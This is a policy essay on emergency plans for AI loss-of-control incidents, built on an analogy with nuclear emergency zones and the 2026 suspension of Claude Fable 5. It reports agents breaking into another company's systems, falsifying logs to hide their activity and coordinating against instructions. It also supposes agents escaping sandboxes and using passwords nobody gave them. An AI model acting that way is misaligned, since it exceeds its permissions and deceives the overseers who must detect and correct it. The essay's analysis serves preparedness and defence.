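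Even careful staff will make some mistakes when they configure sandboxes. If a sandbox has 200 settings and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Most mistakes would be harmless, but a capable agent that tries many routes is more likely than an ordinary program to find a harmful one.

Errors in a safety distance usually have milder effects than errors in an agent's permissions. If a planner allows 1,440 feet around the 64,000-pound explosives store instead of 1,600, the pressure at the nearest house in an explosion would be only slightly higher than intended, but one wrong setting may open a sandbox completely. A second, independent limit would help, such as a payment cap that still applies after the agent has left its sandbox.

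### Permissions and the four properties

Some limits on agents are as passive as an empty field around a plant. A missing bank connection needs nobody's attention, and neither does the €500 rule if the software enforcing it is sound. Approval by a person is the least passive limit, and the test with 1,053 programmers shows how quickly attention fades.

The invoice agent's daily loss through payments is easy to calculate to the nearest euro. Most safety distances are less precise because they depend on estimates of wind and leaks. The calculation doesn't work for permission to read data or run code, because the harm depends on what the agent finds and does. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to run any code can do so without its supervisor knowing, and many Claude Code users have granted nearly that much permission.

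Whether a limit is independent depends on who enforces it. A company that writes the agent, runs its sandbox and provides the classifier that checks its actions could make the same mistake in all three. A limit that the bank enforces avoids this, but the bank would have to know which payments come from the agent. That is one practical reason for NIST's work on identity.

The main weakness of permissions as a boundary is that they can be removed quickly and without others noticing, since a user can switch off a category of checks with one click. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper describes a partial remedy, a lock that needs two keys held by different people. A bank could require two people to approve a higher limit for an agent and apply the change only after 24 hours. Some banks already make customers wait before a higher transfer limit takes effect. The delay would prevent both the agent and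 an impatient accountant from raising the limit during a fault.

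## What would an emergency plan for AI contain without a zone on a map?

When limits on agents fail, as several did in 2026, somebody has to protect the people the agents could harm. Around a nuclear plant, an emergency plan sets out how to do this. It has a trigger that starts the response, a way of knowing whom to warn, protective actions prepared in advance, rehearsals, and an authority in charge. Most of these depend on the emergency planning zone, because officials can read off the map which sirens to sound and which roads to clear. A plan for AI would need the same parts but could not rely on a map.

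### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The closest case to a real emergency withdrawal began on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government directive at 5.21 pm Eastern time that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models.

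Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public explanation comes mostly from Anthropic, which objected to the order. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with foreign users.

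The government used export controls. Under American rules, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

How quickly it did so is unclear. Quick Heal's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, a copy of a press article, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9.59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order (Willison (2026), in *13th June 2026*). He got an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

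The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, after about 18 days. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests.

Users seem to have coped well, mainly because the model was so new. *Total Recall*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, describes substantial disruption as unlikely because most companies had not yet built anything important on Fable 5. It did not count affected firms, but its judgement is plausible because the model had been on sale for only three days and had a close substitute. The episode shows how fast a provider can withdraw a model, but very little about how users would manage if they had relied on it for a year. Birchall reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers.

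### What would trigger the plan?

American reactor operators tie each emergency class to conditions that the NRC has approved in advance, such as a radiation reading or a loss of cooling. The supervisor on duty checks the instruments against this list. Nobody has written such a list for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. Experts also disagree about which warning signs matter most.

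The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels modelled on those that intelligence agencies use. Analysts would look for seven indicators, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, and getting resources without permission.

| Level | Evidence of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
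| 3 | Several cases in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fails, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm |

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard these levels are to apply, since two careful analysts could rate it three levels apart. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, which suggests Level 1. But they got into another company's systems and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR found that they also worked together when they were supposed to work separately. The case therefore meets at least three of the institute's indicators and also involves concealment, which suggests Level 4.

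The levels also describe the evidence about AI in general, whereas a reactor's emergency class describes one reactor. A hospital manager who heard that the world had moved from Level 2 to Level 3 would not know whether to switch anything off. The institute plans to publish specific countermeasures later.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a narrower standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A shared score would help, since Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. But all four criteria measure the hazard, and a decision to withdraw a model should also depend on how many hospitals would lose access to it.

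### Whom do incident reports reach?

Reactor operators in the United States must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The laws on AI incidents allow much longer:

| | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
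| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU, code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

As Stix and colleagues note, SB 53 lists loss of control among the incidents developers must report. But the definition covers only loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose agents broke into a company without injuring anyone might have nothing to report under that heading, although a separate heading covers models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways.

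These deadlines suit investigators, who need a reasonably complete account, but they are too late for a warning. The reports also go to officials, who have no general duty to pass them on to the people at risk. California's emergency office will publish an anonymised summary once a year.

The United States and China are trying to set up a faster route between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel at their summit days later (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI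 Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has only partly done the first, because its reporting duties are in state laws and there is no general federal one. Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Several incidents in 2026 would have met Triolo's trigger, but perhaps none would have met Chan's.

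### Withdrawal, cancelled access and manual operation

The quickest protective action is to withdraw the model. A provider can do this in minutes if the model runs on the provider's own computers, far faster than any town can evacuate. But it can do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the latter, he wants governments to invest beforehand in restricting what an AI system could attack, since nothing done afterwards would help.

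A narrower action is to cancel agents' access. The model can still answer questions, but it can no longer send payments or change files. The provider can stop the model from using tools through its own service, but only the customer can cancel the agents' passwords. If the customer forgets, anyone who has copied a password can keep using it. The job takes longer when agents that have been idle for months still have access.

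The last action is to work without the model. Some customers can switch to another one, as Fable 5's users did. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, analysts at the research firm Gartner, advised companies to choose the substitute based on the risk of the work rather than rely on the provider's default. A weaker model may be fine for summarising meetings but unsafe for drug charts. A substitute from the same provider is useless if the fault or the government order covers all of that provider's models.

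If no substitute is good enough, staff have to do the work by hand. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the economy. If they do, a hospital would need its manual skills every few months and could not treat them as a precaution against an unlikely event.

Withdrawing a model can itself do harm, as the evacuation around Fukushima did. A provider that does so because of a minor fault may interrupt treatment for thousands of patients.

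### A hypothetical withdrawal, hour by hour

In an invented case, a provider discovers that agents running on one of its models are using passwords that nobody gave them. Two kinds of organisation in one region depend on the model.

The first is a group of hospitals whose emergency departments treat 500 of the region's 1,000 emergency patients a day. The hospitals use a software company's product for notes, referrals and test results, and don't know which AI model it runs on. Without the product, their emergency departments can treat only 60% of their usual number of patients. The region's other emergency departments could each take 25% more patients than usual.

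The second is a grid operator. Its agent drafts the next day's plan for which power stations will run. Engineers must send the plan out by 2 pm, and writing it by hand takes them four hours. The agent has no access to the equipment.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 am | A customer reports an agent that used somebody else's password. The provider finds the same behaviour at 40 other customers. |
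| 9 am | The provider's staff confirm the fault. They have no agreed trigger, so they call the chief executive and debate how serious it is. |
| 10 am | The provider stops the model from using tools through its service. The hospitals' software only reads and writes text, so it still works. The grid operator's agent stops before it has drafted anything. |
| 11 am | Some customers connect the model to tools through their own software, which the provider can't block, and the break-ins continue. The provider decides to withdraw the model at noon and emails its customers. The grid operator's email goes to the purchasing department. The hospitals are not customers, so they get no email. |
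| Noon | The model goes offline. The hospitals' software shows an error. The grid engineers discover that they have no draft and start by hand. |
| 2 pm | The grid plan is due, but the engineers are only halfway through. |
| 4 pm | The plan goes out two hours late, and the operator pays for extra reserve power to be safe. Ambulances turned away from one affected hospital arrive at another. |
| 8 pm | The software company switches to a different model that it has never tested for this work. Some of the hospitals refuse to use it until the morning. |

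The affected hospitals have to send away 40% of 500 patients, or 200 a day. The others have room for 25% of 500, or 125. That leaves 75 patients a day without a place, about three an hour, and by 8 pm about 25 people have nowhere to go. The earliest legal deadline for telling any authority, California's 24 hours, would not yet have expired.

A phone call to the grid operator's control room at 10 am would have solved the operator's problem, because the engineers would have finished at 2 pm. A warning would have helped the hospitals less. The ambulance service could have stopped sending patients from one affected department to another, but the region would still have been short of 75 places a day. Practice at working without the software would have helped more. If staff had been able to treat 80% of their usual number of patients without it, the affected hospitals would have sent away 100 patients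 a day, and the other hospitals could have taken them all.

Cutting off the hospitals also did nothing to contain the fault, because their software could not use a password. The provider could safely have left it running overnight while the software company tested a substitute. It withdrew the model from everyone because it didn't know which customers could keep using it without harm. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, when it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

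### Nobody has a list of who depends on a model

A nuclear planner doesn't need the names of the people in the zone. The census gives their number, the sirens reach all of them, and each house has a local authority responsible for it.

An AI provider's customer list leaves out many of the people and services that depend on its model. Suppose a provider has 300,000 business customers, and one in 100 of them sells software built on the model to 200 clients each. Those 3,000 customers would have 600,000 clients in total, twice the number of the provider's own customers, and the provider would not know who they are. Cloud companies that resell the model add another layer. A hospital at the end of the chain may not know that it depends on the model unless its supplier tells it. Forrester advises companies to ask their suppliers which models each product uses and whether the suppliers have tested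 a replacement.

Like a siren, an error message reaches every dependent system at once without a list, but it arrives at the moment of the loss, so it gives no time to prepare, and it may appear on a screen that nobody is watching. Some software companies partly address this by switching off an old service for a few minutes at announced times before they retire it, so that forgotten users notice and complain. An AI provider could do the same once a quarter, with regulators warning hospitals and utilities beforehand. This would find dependents that a questionnaire would miss, though even a short outage carries some risk.

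An emergency plan for AI could contain a register of which services depend on which models, instead of a zone on a map. A complete register is probably impossible, because software companies can change models in an afternoon and the entries would soon be wrong. It would also show attackers which model to disable to close the most hospitals. Suppliers may regard the information as a trade secret.

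These objections are much weaker against a register limited to critical infrastructure. Operators would supply the entries, since they have to know their own systems anyway, and each regulator could keep its part confidential. EU banks already file registers of their technology suppliers. An entry for AI would need the model's name, what it does, how many hours the service can run without it, and a phone number that somebody answers at night. If a country has 800 hospitals, utilities and payment companies with ten such products each, the register would have 8,000 entries, which is a small database.

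The most useful entry would be the number of hours needed to withdraw the model. Officials could use it to work out the order in which to withdraw the model, much as planners use estimates of how long an evacuation would take. It would also be the least reliable entry, because an operator can only find out the number by trying.

### Rehearsals and the authority in charge

Governments have held few exercises on AI emergencies, at least in public. CISA ran a tabletop exercise in June 2024 with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and a second one that September. Participants talked through security incidents involving AI systems, and the agency used the results to write a guide to sharing information.

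Think tanks have rehearsed more extreme events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises on loss of control and found that policymakers knew little about the possible consequences. These exercises train senior decision-makers. No government appears to have rehearsed the more ordinary task of running a hospital ward or a control room for a day without its AI model. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for AI developers, but hospitals need them too.

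It is also unclear who would be in charge. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the US government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control. Yet in the Fable 5 order of June 2026, the government fell back on export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, although an American could have used the reported bypass just as easily. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

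China has gone further, at least in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The think tank Chatham House suggests extending existing international arrangements, such as the Financial Stability Board's procedures for coordinating governments in a financial crisis.

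The knowledge needed in an AI emergency is spread out, so a single new agency might not be the best way to handle one. In the hypothetical case, the provider understands the fault, the health ministry knows the hospitals, and the energy regulator knows the grid operator. The plan would have to name the office that gets them on one call at 10 am, and give that office the power to make the provider wait an hour before switching off the hospitals' software.
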